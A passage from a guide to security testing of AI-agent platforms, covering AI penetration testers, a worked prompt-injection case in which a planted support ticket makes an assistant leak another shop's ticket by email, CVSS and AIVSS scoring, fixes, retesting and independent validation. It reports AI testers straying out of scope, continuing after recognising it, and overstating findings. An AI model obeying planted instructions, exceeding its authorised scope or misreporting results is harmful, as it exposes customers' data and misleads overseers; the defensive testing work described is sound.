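| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
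| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 (97%) | |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, although two of the professionals found more valid vulnerabilities. Among its errors, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with default passwords because the server returned status code 200. The server had actually rejected the passwords and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. ARTEMIS also handled graphical interfaces badly, and missed a way to take over a Windows machine that eight of the ten professionals found through a web console. But it exploited an old server that the professionals' browsers could not open, because it worked from the command line.

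The paper's abstract contrasts $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 variant used GPT-5 alone and came seventh, while the variant that came second cost $59 an hour.

Ten hours is short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models are old, so the study is a poor guide to what AI testers can currently do.

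### AI testers in late 2026

AI testers now usually find more flaws in a given time than people working without AI, and most of the flaws the best ones report are real. They still overrate severity and often misjudge whether a bug matters for security.

The largest set of human-checked results comes from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source code. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The 94.2% rate may not apply to the more than 80% of candidates that those firms hadn't reviewed, because the reviewed ones weren't necessarily typical.

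AI-assigned severity ratings are less reliable than the findings themselves. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that reviewers assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings in Anthropic's public ledger with those of the software's maintainers. Among findings rated by both, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

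Garrity also doubts that such a high share of findings were valid, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since fixes take time and the ledger covered only about a tenth of all findings.

Results from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, help to explain the disagreement. On November 5, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *A gold ceremony to remember* reports that the maintainers confirmed only five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 (91%) pointed to real defects, and most of the dispute was about whether those defects affected security. A review in June also produced few confirmed vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on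 curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and raised 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported that the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. Curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so other software may have more serious flaws left to find.

There is less evidence on live systems. Yu and colleagues also ran an AI agent alone, which made 22 valid findings, compared with an average of 15.3 for people with an AI assistant and 5.6 for those without. However, the agent never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 assisted testers and three of the 20 unassisted testers did. This was a single run with one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and stronger models can go further. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep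 attacks.

### The load on reviewers

Curl's maintainers were among the first to be overwhelmed by AI-written reports, many of them worthless. By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), bad reports were no longer the problem, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. In a May post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg described more than one report a day and longer working hours than ever before. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), give the time needed to assess each issue as "hours to days". Several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw.

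*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty programme after invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) describes the pause as temporary.

Yu and colleagues found that the assisted testers produced 411 candidates for experts to check, compared with 139 from the unassisted testers. The experts rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's candidates, and the paper's other figures imply about 19% for the unassisted group. These rejection rates are fairly close, so most of the experts' extra work came from the larger number of candidates.

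A testing firm can avoid passing this work on to its client. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic contacts a project before sending it a large batch. (Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic then sends them directly.)

### What people add, and where they fail

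In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 85% of 167 people with penetration-testing experience would keep humans involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risks and safety boundaries, and the second was to check results.

People are also better than tools at recognising business-logic flaws, in which every step is allowed but the result is wrong. For example, a shop might give customers a $10 voucher with each large order, and its AI assistant might refund the order without cancelling the voucher. No access check has failed, so a tool has nothing obvious to flag, but someone who knows how the shop works will see that customers can collect free vouchers.

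The controlled study offers some support for keeping people involved. The unassisted testers made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. One assisted tester rejected the AI's conclusion that it had run out of attack routes, and the AI then got into the internal network. Another accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

That second tester illustrates the opposing argument, that people tend to approve work that looks finished. Fujiyama and Shamim cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct, and AI-written reports usually come with a fluent explanation.

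Reviewers also make mistakes on routine work. *SIR-Bench* (2026) states that experienced analysts sorting security alerts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. These figures are at best a rough guide to errors in reviewing penetration-test findings, because they concern alerts and the paper attributes them only to operational data.

Evidence on how consistently experts judge findings is mixed. Two experts in the study by Yu and colleagues independently gave the same severity to 115 of 128 findings (89.8%). Their agreement was high (kappa 0.859, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they used a fixed scale on findings that had already passed review, so we can't infer from this how often experts agree that a finding is real. Experts can also change their minds. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* describes confirming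 a curl vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

People are best used to decide questions of scope, business impact and disputed evidence, while programs repeat the exploits and collect the records. Software can also help merge duplicates. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), the best model misclassified only about one of 50 findings that experts had sorted, though it was matching them against a list of known flaws, which a real test doesn't have. Strict automatic filters can discard real findings, as *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) acknowledges, so a person should check some of the rejected ones.

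It also helps to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has examined the evidence. In *ATOBench* (2026), a study of AI testers whose targets return misleading evidence, a human expert audited all 450 records without seeing the automatic decisions.

### Supervising an AI tester

Telling an AI tester the scope does not reliably keep it within that scope. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 AI-assisted testers went out of scope, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the unassisted group made eight, though four people accounted for 87% of the 505. One assistant refused to test out-of-scope networks but tested some later in the same session.

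The limits therefore have to be outside the model, for example in the firewall in the rules of engagement or in a program that checks the target of every tool call against a fixed list before running it. *PentestChain* (2026) describes an AI testing system that fixes its list when a scan starts, offers no general tools for writing files or running commands, and logs every call. The system has a tool that runs exploits, so it may still need a person's approval for risky steps.

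For the example platform, these steps could include refunds, password changes, deletions and anything that might reach a real customer. Approval must not extend the scope. In one session that Yu and colleagues studied, the assistant offered an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and the tester selected it. The assistant later identified the network as out of scope but continued because the tester had approved it. The program that checks targets should refuse any address that isn't on the list, even if the tester approves it.

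People can also supervise agents while they run. Lin and colleagues had someone watch each agent constantly while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. They could stop an agent in three independent ways: by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. They saw no out-of-scope activity. But at $60 an hour, watching a 16-hour run would cost $960, slightly more than the $944 in model costs for the more expensive version of ARTEMIS.

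The test log should also record every approval. It should be stored on a machine that the agent can't write to, because otherwise an agent that makes a mistake could damage the record of it.

AI testing agents are exposed to hostile content because they read whatever the target returns. On the copy, this includes the test team's own planted tickets, and an agent might follow the instructions in one. A malicious target could do more damage. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) found that a hostile target could take over the operator's machine when the operator used any of ten out of 12 popular open-source AI testing tools. It recommends designing the system as if the model were malicious. The agent therefore needs a separate machine, as MCP Inspector does, and keys that have a spending limit and expire after the test.

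*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* notes that no shared public benchmark measures whether AI testers stay in scope. Human testers can check this on a small scale by putting a decoy server on the copy's network and leaving it off the target list. If the firewall logs an attempt to reach the decoy, the agent needs closer supervision.

### Worked example: 27,123 reports

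If a directory of MCP servers received all 27,123 of SCAN-MCP's reports, reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take about 13,600 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a $315 AI scan produced 3,560 findings that cost $128,000 to review, also at 30 minutes each. At the same hourly cost, reviewing the directory's reports would cost about $975,000.

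Merging similar reports would save only 6% of the work. The directory has 400 hours, enough for 800 reviews, so it has to choose.

It spends the first 150 hours on a random sample of 300 reports, 75 from each of four groups. The group sizes below are real, but the review results are invented.

| Group | Reports | Confirmed in the sample | Estimated number that reviewers would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
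| Tool chains | 8,422 | 60 of 75 | 6,738 |
| Single tools, access control | 4,933 | 48 of 75 | 3,157 |
| Single tools, injection | 6,384 | 66 of 75 | 5,618 |
| Single tools, other | 7,384 | 36 of 75 | 3,544 |
| Total | 27,123 | 210 of 300 | 19,057 |

The directory calculates the last column by multiplying each group's size by the share confirmed in its sample. The total is about 70% of all reports, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 75%.

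The directory mixes 20 reports known to be false into the reviewers' queue. Reviewing them takes another ten hours. If the reviewers confirm four of them, they are probably accepting other false reports too, which would make the estimates too high.

The remaining 240 hours are enough for 480 reports. A random sample would be a poor choice here, because the aim is now to find the most dangerous flaws. The directory could divide the reviews like this:

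- 280 go to reports of command execution or data theft on the most widely used servers, starting with those that a stranger could exploit.
- 150 go to tool chains on servers with at least 50 tools, which the researchers' own sample missed.
- 50 go to random reports from the bottom of the ranking. If several turn out to be serious, the ranking is wrong and the directory should change it.

The model's severity rating can help order the review queue, but the number of users and the access an attacker needs should count for more. When reviewers confirm a flaw, they look for the same code in other servers, since one confirmation may settle several reports.

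The other 26,343 reports remain unconfirmed. The directory's operators can tell maintainers about these reports and offer to send them, but they shouldn't label a server vulnerable because of a report that nobody has reproduced.

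## Rating, reporting, fixing and retesting

Suppose the review confirms the leak between the two shops, in which a stranger's ticket makes shop A's assistant fetch one of shop B's tickets and email it out. In 40 runs before any repair, the model used ticket search to request the shop B ticket 14 times, and the search returned it every time. The canary reached the testers' mailbox in nine runs (22.5%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 38%).

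### Scoring the leak with CVSS

Most security reports use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a set of multiple-choice answers about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* notes that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Rapid7 (2023) lists the base metrics of version 4.0, which cover how an attacker exploits the flaw and what damage follows, both in the vulnerable system and in others. According to Splunk's *CVSS*, the base metrics assume the worst case and stay the same over time. The testers answer them like this:

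| Metric | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The ticket form is on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no security measure to defeat |
| Attack requirements | None or present | Assessors could disagree |
| Privileges required | None | The form needs no login |
| User interaction | Passive | A worker only has to ask for a summary |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read any of shop B's tickets |
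| Integrity | Low | The agent sends an email that nobody requested |
| Availability, and all effects on other systems | None | |

The score is 7.1 (High) if the testers rate attack requirements as "none" and 6.0 (Medium) if they rate them as "present".

### Where CVSS fits poorly

How the attack requirements metric should treat chance is disputed. Sysdig explains the metric with Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that attackers can exploit only by winning a race condition, sometimes after many attempts. A model that follows instructions in a planted ticket in some runs and ignores them in others looks similar, but the attacker can leave the ticket in the queue and wait for it to work without further effort. Because the metric has only two values, an attack that works in 2% of runs can get the same score as one that works in 90%.

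The harm also depends on which tools the model can call. If the company later adds a tool that changes prices, the same planted ticket could do more damage, and the old score would be too low. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that CVSS 3.1 has no built-in way to represent inflated computing bills, endless tool loops or effects between tenants, and considers version 4.0 better suited to LLM-based systems.

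A flaw's rating can depend as much on the rating method as on the flaw itself. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk-rating method. Six were Critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, data-exposure flaws averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, although an AI judge classed those skills as suspicious. The judge could be wrong, so this is weaker evidence that CVSS underrates these flaws.

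CVSS also handles lasting effects poorly. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric for recovery, but supplemental metrics don't change the score. A false returns address that stays in the assistant's notes for months could therefore score the same as one that appears in a single answer.

### Newer ways to rate AI findings

OWASP AI Exchange recommends considering four additional factors for agents: how much the agent can do autonomously, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The leak is serious in terms of autonomy and reversibility, because the agent sends the email without approval and nobody can recall it. The false returns address, in contrast, persists across sessions, but a worker can delete it. OWASP AI Exchange gives no weights for these factors, so testers have to explain their judgement in words.

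OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) does produce a number. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19. OWASP starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 - CVSS) × factor sum / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten properties of the agent, such as autonomy and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.97 if a working exploit exists but nobody is known to have used it in an attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

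The example agent might get a full point each for autonomy, use of natural language and unpredictable behaviour, and half a point each for tools, context, opacity and persistence. The sum is 5, so a CVSS score of 7.1 becomes 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 8.5. A CVSS score of 6.0 becomes 7.9. Both adjusted scores are High, so the dispute over attack requirements no longer affects the band.

AIVSS has several problems of its own:

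- All ten of OWASP's worked examples come out High or Critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. OWASP chose serious risks as examples, but a scale that puts nearly everything near the top is little help in deciding what to fix first.
- The formula has no place for a measured success rate. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, so the leak would score only 8.2 on a perfectly predictable agent that leaked every time.
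- Irreversibility isn't one of the ten factors.
- Strong protection limits the score to 6.7, which is Medium, however bad the harm would be. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal. Testers shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4.

Microsoft has its own scheme, which classifies vulnerabilities in its AI systems by type and also takes into account how easy they are to exploit. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets the lowest level. The planted ticket would probably get that level too, because it lets an attacker steal data without improving their hacking ability. Anthropic's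 scale is therefore wrong for rating findings in a deployed platform.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the related criticism that a jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their own models, and favors bringing the work under a body such as OWASP. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS.

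The testers report the leak as "High" and include the CVSS answers, the measured rate and a sentence on each of OWASP AI Exchange's four factors. If another assessor disagrees with the rating, the reader can then see which answer they dispute.

### Deciding what to fix first

Severity alone doesn't determine which flaws to fix first. In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to prioritize fixes by whether a system is exposed, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what they gain. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies must meet the resulting deadlines in every case from about December 7. It also quotes a practitioner asking who will make sure that agencies assess risk properly instead of treating the assessment as a formality.

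The leak would rank near the top under these criteria because anyone can use the form and a script could submit the tickets. In some cases, CISA also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. The company should do the same by checking the live logs for any ticket search whose shop number differs from the worker's shop.

### Writing up a finding

Another person should be able to repeat the test from the report and its attachments, without phoning the tester.

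| What to record | Entry for the leak |
|---|---|
| Versions | Application build, exact model version, tool descriptions and index snapshot |
| Configuration | System prompt, sampling settings, no approval step for emails, email stand-in connected |
| Identities | Anonymous visitor, ordinary worker at shop A, ticket belonging to shop B |
| Inputs | Full text of the planted ticket and the worker's question |
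| Conditions | The ticket is in the queue and the worker asks for a summary |
| Runs | 40, with a reset before each; 14 searches for the shop B ticket and nine emails |
| Baseline | 50 harmless tickets, no unrequested emails |
| Observed effect | Shop B's canary in the testers' mailbox |
| Logs | Request identifiers and times, with entries from the host, ticket search and mailbox |

The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, recommends recording configurations, login requirements, dependencies and assumptions about exposure. The text of a working attack should go in a restricted attachment, because managers and shops will probably share the main report.

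If someone repeated the 40 runs, anything from about two to 16 emails, instead of nine, would not be surprising. The write-up should therefore begin with the test that doesn't depend on chance, in which a fixed program replaces the model, calls ticket search with shop B's number from a shop A login, and receives the ticket every time.

### What the whole report must state

The report should open with the question from the scope and a direct answer. Here, a stranger could read shop B's tickets on the version tested. The rest should include:

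- the coverage matrix, with its notes on the untested and partly tested cells
- the assumptions, such as that the live platform has the same code and settings as the copy, and that the supplier's email server behaves like the stand-in
- what the testers knew and which accounts they had
- the dates of testing, the versions tested and any repairs the company made in between
- events outside the plan, such as contact with an address that wasn't on the target list, and any test data still in the system

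The testing dates matter more than the date on the report's cover. If the testers finish on November 20 and the provider replaces the model on November 25, a report dated December 1 describes the platform with the old model.

### Four fixes for one finding

Rey (2025), in *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help*, demonstrates a similar flaw, in which a model with broad database access let a user retrieve other customers' financial transactions. In both cases, the program acting for the user has more access than the user.

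Suppose the testers go back to the unrepaired version and try four fixes, one at a time. For each fix, they run the original ticket 40 times, then spend an hour rewriting the ticket and run the best new version 40 times. The results are invented.

| Fix | Emails from the original ticket | Emails from the best rewrite | Fixed program asks for shop B's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the system prompt forbids searches of other shops | 2 | 8 | Ticket returned |
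| A detector screens incoming tickets | 0 | 6 | Ticket returned |
| The host withdraws the email tool during summaries | 0 | 0 | Ticket returned |
| Ticket search compares the shop number with the worker's login | 0 | 0 | Refused |

The first two fixes only lower the rate, because a rule in the prompt isn't access control and a rewritten ticket can get past a detector. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic trained a classifier to block one technique for bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and that it does so in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the classifier stops other techniques.

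Withdrawing the email tool during summaries limits the harm because the assistant can't send the email then. But shop B's ticket still enters shop A's prompt, so the worker may see it or the answer page may leak it through an image. The tool also becomes available again when a worker asks the assistant to write to a customer.

The ticket-search check removes the cause of the leak between shops. A planted ticket could still cause shop A's other tickets to be emailed out, so the report lists that as a separate finding with its own fix, such as requiring a worker to approve each email.

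OWASP's AIVSS guidance offers a rough way to choose. When the agent's properties add far more to the score than the CVSS part does, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. Here those properties add 1.4 to a CVSS score of 7.1, so the company should add the missing check first. It can then add the other restrictions as extra protection, if they don't disrupt ordinary work.

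### How many AI findings get fixed

The best available figures come from customers of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) gives earlier figures for the share of findings fixed, and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* gives the repair times.

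| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI findings rated high risk | 32% | 32% |
| All findings rated high risk | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Median time to fix them | 19 days | 36 days |

In both years, organisations fixed a smaller share of findings from AI tests than from any other type of test. For comparison, they fixed 77.3% of high-risk API findings in the 2026 data.

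Cobalt attributes the longer repair time to teams having fixed the easy problems first and now reaching those that need design changes or help from a supplier. That is plausible, but the published figures don't separate easy fixes from hard ones. The median repair time also covers only fixed findings, and more than half of the high-risk AI findings were still open.

The type of finding may explain part of the gap. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of Cobalt's AI findings, and a team that can't patch the model may leave such a finding open even after limiting the damage. It would help to record these findings as "harm limited", with the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

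Managers may also overestimate how often their organisations make repairs on time. In the 2026 report, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

### The retest

The testers have one day for retesting and start with the leak. They confirm that the copy runs the repaired version, then use the fixed program to send six calls from a worker's account at shop A.

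| Shop number in the call | Ticket requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A | Shop A's | Ticket returned, as it should be |
| Shop B | Shop B's | Refused |
| Missing | Shop B's | Refused |
| Both shops, as a list | Shop B's | Refused |
| Shop B, as text instead of a number | Shop B's | Refused |
| Shop A | Shop B's | Ticket returned; should be refused |

The repaired code compares the shop number in the call with the login but doesn't check which shop owns the ticket. The testers mark the finding "partly fixed". That afternoon, the developers make ticket search look up the ticket's owner as well. The testers repeat all six calls, and the last one now fails as it should.

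Next, the testers put the real model back and run the original ticket, followed by variants. OWASP AI Exchange suggests synonyms, encodings and changes of format. On the example platform, the testers also try German and an instruction split across several replies, and look for other routes to the same data, such as attachments and searches by customer name. The canary shouldn't arrive in any run, but its absence is convincing only if the log contains some refused searches. If a fix only lowers the attack's success rate, the testers would need the before-and-after comparison used for measuring attacks.

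The last retests check that ordinary use still works. Workers at both shops open their own tickets, a supervisor makes a large refund, and the assistant summarises the 50 harmless tickets again. If a repair blocked the leak by breaking ticket search, someone would soon be tempted to disable the repair.

Repairing the copy doesn't protect the live platform, so the company installs the fix there too, and the testers then use the two test shops to resend the second and sixth calls. The final report keeps the original rating and adds the version containing the fix, the date and the result of each test. Fixes that the testers didn't have time to retest that day get the status "not retested", even if the developers say they work.

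### Changes that call for new tests

OWASP AI Exchange recommends running injection tests regularly, and at least before deployment. Repeating the full 20 days of testing for every release would be impractical, so the company can automate the fixed program's calls and a small set of attacks, and bring testers back for larger changes.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the current version | Injection through every input, with new success rates |
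| Prompt | Developers shorten the system prompt | The same attacks, plus the harmless tickets |
| Tool | The email tool gains a "bcc" field | Direct calls, pairs of tools, and attacks that aim at the new function |
| Data source | The index starts to include customer reviews | Tenant labels, planted documents and deletion |
| Permission | Workers may refund $200 instead of $100 | Limits for each role, and the ratings of open findings |

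A new model doesn't affect the check in ticket search, so the calls that test it need repeating only if the code around it changes. A change in permissions, however, can make an attack more damaging even if the model behaves the same. For example, doubling the refund limit doubles the amount an attacker can steal with a planted ticket.

OWASP adds newly discovered attack techniques and scheduled risk reviews to the reasons for reassessment. It also warns that changes can combine to create a risk that nobody would find by examining each one separately. If the company adds customer reviews in March and a tool for changing prices in April, the April test should include a customer review containing instructions to change a price.

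## Independent validation of the assessment

Independent validation is a check of the assessment by people who neither built the system nor produced the findings. The 20 tester-days don't include it. Companies use "independent" for at least four arrangements.

| Who checks | What they can catch | Conflict of interest that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another tester in the same team | Missing steps, misread logs, doubtful ratings | They share a manager, a method and a deadline with the first tester |
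| An internal team outside development | Developers' wrong assumptions, with full access to code and prompts | Their employer wants to launch the product |
| An outside firm that the company pays | Attacks that nobody inside considered | The company sets the scope and may or may not hire the firm again |
| An assessor answerable to a regulator or accreditor | Missing or altered evidence, and departures from written rules | The company usually still pays, and the assessor may look only at what the rules list |

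On the example platform, the testing firm is independent of the developers but not of its own findings. A colleague at the firm who took no part in the test could still catch many errors. (The survey of public MCP servers, in which one person verified all 68 findings, lacked even that.)

An outside firm can still have a stake in the result of an assessment. A firm that sold the company the detector that screens tickets, for example, has a reason not to look for ways to bypass it. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, bars assessors from assessing a service within two years of advising on it.

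Answering to an accreditor can also narrow what an assessor tests. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* tells assessors not to enforce unwritten requirements, which it calls "ghost rules". This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but if no written rule covers planted tickets, an assessor has little reason to try them.

### A validation step by step

The validators receive the report, its attachments, the full test log and a copy of the tested version of the platform. They don't speak to the original testers about a test until they have recorded their own result.

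1. **Check the scope against the system.** The validators draw their own map from the copy's configuration and network connections, then compare it with the testers' map. Suppose they find that the company also turns emails from a support mailbox into tickets. The testers used only the web form, so the mailbox goes into the coverage matrix as "untested".
2. **Repeat a sample of the findings.** They follow only the written steps. If they have to ask for a missing one, the finding may be real but the report is incomplete.
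3. **Repeat a sample of the tests reported clean.** They first check in the log that the request reached the control it was meant to test.
4. **Confirm the fixes.** FedRAMP separates verification, which asks whether the provider implemented what it documented, from validation, which asks whether this has the intended result. The first repair of ticket search would have passed verification, because the code did what its description said, but failed validation, because a call from shop A could still return shop B's ticket.
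5. **Record disagreements.** If the validators rate the leak Medium and the testers rate it High, the report gives both ratings and the reasons. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor's summary has to include failures and areas of dispute, and the assessor must check that the provider hasn't inappropriately altered the results.

Companies are most likely to skip the third step, because repeating a test that found nothing looks like a waste of money. But developers usually discover a false finding when they try to fix it, whereas nobody goes back to a test that wrongly found nothing.

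### Worked example: 30 findings and 200 clean tests

Suppose the final report has 30 findings, six of them rated High, and 200 clean tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all 200 should give the same result every time, as with direct requests and calls from the fixed program. The validators choose their samples after the report is final, so the testers can't know which tests to take extra care over.

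| Group | Total | Repeated | How the validators choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings rated High | 6 | 6 | All of them |
| Other findings | 24 | 8 | At random |
| Clean tests | 200 | 40 | At random |
| Clean tests that matter most to the objective | Part of the 200 | 10 more | By judgement |

The validation takes six days: one day for the map, a day and a half for the findings, two days for the clean tests, one day for the fixes and half a day for writing up.

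The random samples support only modest conclusions. If all eight sampled lesser findings are confirmed, as many as six of the 24 could still be false at 95% confidence. If all 40 sampled clean tests are confirmed, as many as 12 of the 200 could still be wrong. The calculation excludes the ten tests chosen by judgement because they aren't typical of the rest.

Suppose one of the 40 fails. The original log shows the server refusing a shop A worker's request for shop B's file, but the validators receive the file. One failure in 40 suggests about five wrong results in the 200, though up to 20 would be consistent with it. The validators should also look for the cause of the failure, because knowing it may help identify which results are wrong.

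In this case, the tester's session had expired, according to the log. The server would have refused any request, so a control request for the worker's own file would have exposed the mistake. The same session was used in 15 of the clean tests. Three of these were in the random sample, where one result was wrong and two held up with a fresh login. The validators repeat the other 12 and find two more wrong results. The remaining 185 tests include 37 from the random sample, all of which held up, so at most 12 of the 185 are likely to be wrong.

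The testing firm then corrects the report and adds the three new failures as findings. If the validators can't find a cause, or if two tests fail for unrelated reasons, it would be safer for the firm to repeat all 200.

A failed repetition is weaker evidence against the original finding when the result depends on the model. The planted ticket leaked shop B's data in nine of 40 runs. If the validators ran it only ten times, they would have about an 8% chance of seeing no leak even if nothing had changed, so they need the full 40 runs. If the testers recorded no successes in 40 runs of an attack and the validators record one in 40, the first result wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the report should give the combined result of one success in 80 runs.

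### A duty to test and a duty to use an independent tester

A rule can require a security test without requiring an independent tester. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, requires operators to test an AI system before deploying it ("shall") but only recommends that they use independent security testers ("should"). A rule that does require independence may still allow testers from inside the organization.

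PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, allows an employee to carry out penetration tests from outside the network if they are organisationally independent. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the clause. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, also allows internal testers for ordinary tests. It is stricter about threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate likely attackers against live systems.

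| Rule | What it requires | Who may do it | Is AI in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | An external penetration test every 12 months and after significant changes | A qualified, organisationally independent employee or outsider | Not in the testing clause |
| DORA, ordinary tests | Yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions | Independent employees or outsiders | Not in the testing articles |
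| DORA, threat-led tests | A test at least every three years, for firms that the authorities select | Outsiders at least every third time, and always for significant banks | Not in the testing articles |
| FedRAMP, Classes B to D | A yearly assessment | A recognised outside assessor or, very rarely, FedRAMP itself | Not in the yearly list of controls |
| EU AI Act | Resistance to attack, for high-risk AI systems | The provider itself, for many of these systems | Yes |
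| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests before release and deployment | Anyone, though ETSI recommends independent testers | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI within an organisation | An outside auditor, for a certificate | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | Adversarial tests of an AI agent | A third party | Yes |

The last three are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

Rules that don't mention AI can still apply to an AI platform. If customers' card numbers end up in tickets, for example, PCI DSS probably covers the ticket database. But a tester could meet the clause on external tests with a conventional test of the website and never plant an instruction in a ticket. The same gap exists in FedRAMP's yearly list for its older certification route, Rev5. The list for Class B includes penetration testing, and the lists for Classes C and D name independent penetration testers and red-team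 exercises, but no control is specific to models or agents. (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels.)

The AI Act, by contrast, covers AI explicitly, but its strictest duties probably wouldn't apply to the example platform, because a shop's support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, so a company should check the current deadlines. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guide to the Act's conformity assessments, but it isn't legally binding and predates the approval of the harmonised standards.

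An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can find all of these in order even if ticket search returns another shop's tickets. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, is more relevant to a shop because it involves attacks on the agent itself, but the shop still needs to know which tools were connected during those attacks.

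### What accreditation establishes about a tester

CREST, an international non-profit body, accredits testing firms and certifies individual testers. The NCSC's CHECK scheme approves companies to test UK government systems. Both give a buyer some assurance about competence and conduct, but a tester who is excellent at breaking into office networks may have little experience with AI agents.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed requirements for the teams that run DORA's threat-led tests. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references. An internal team needs a lead and two others, all employed by the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. None of this experience has to include work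 on AI. ETSI is less specific but recommends testers with skills relevant to the AI system.

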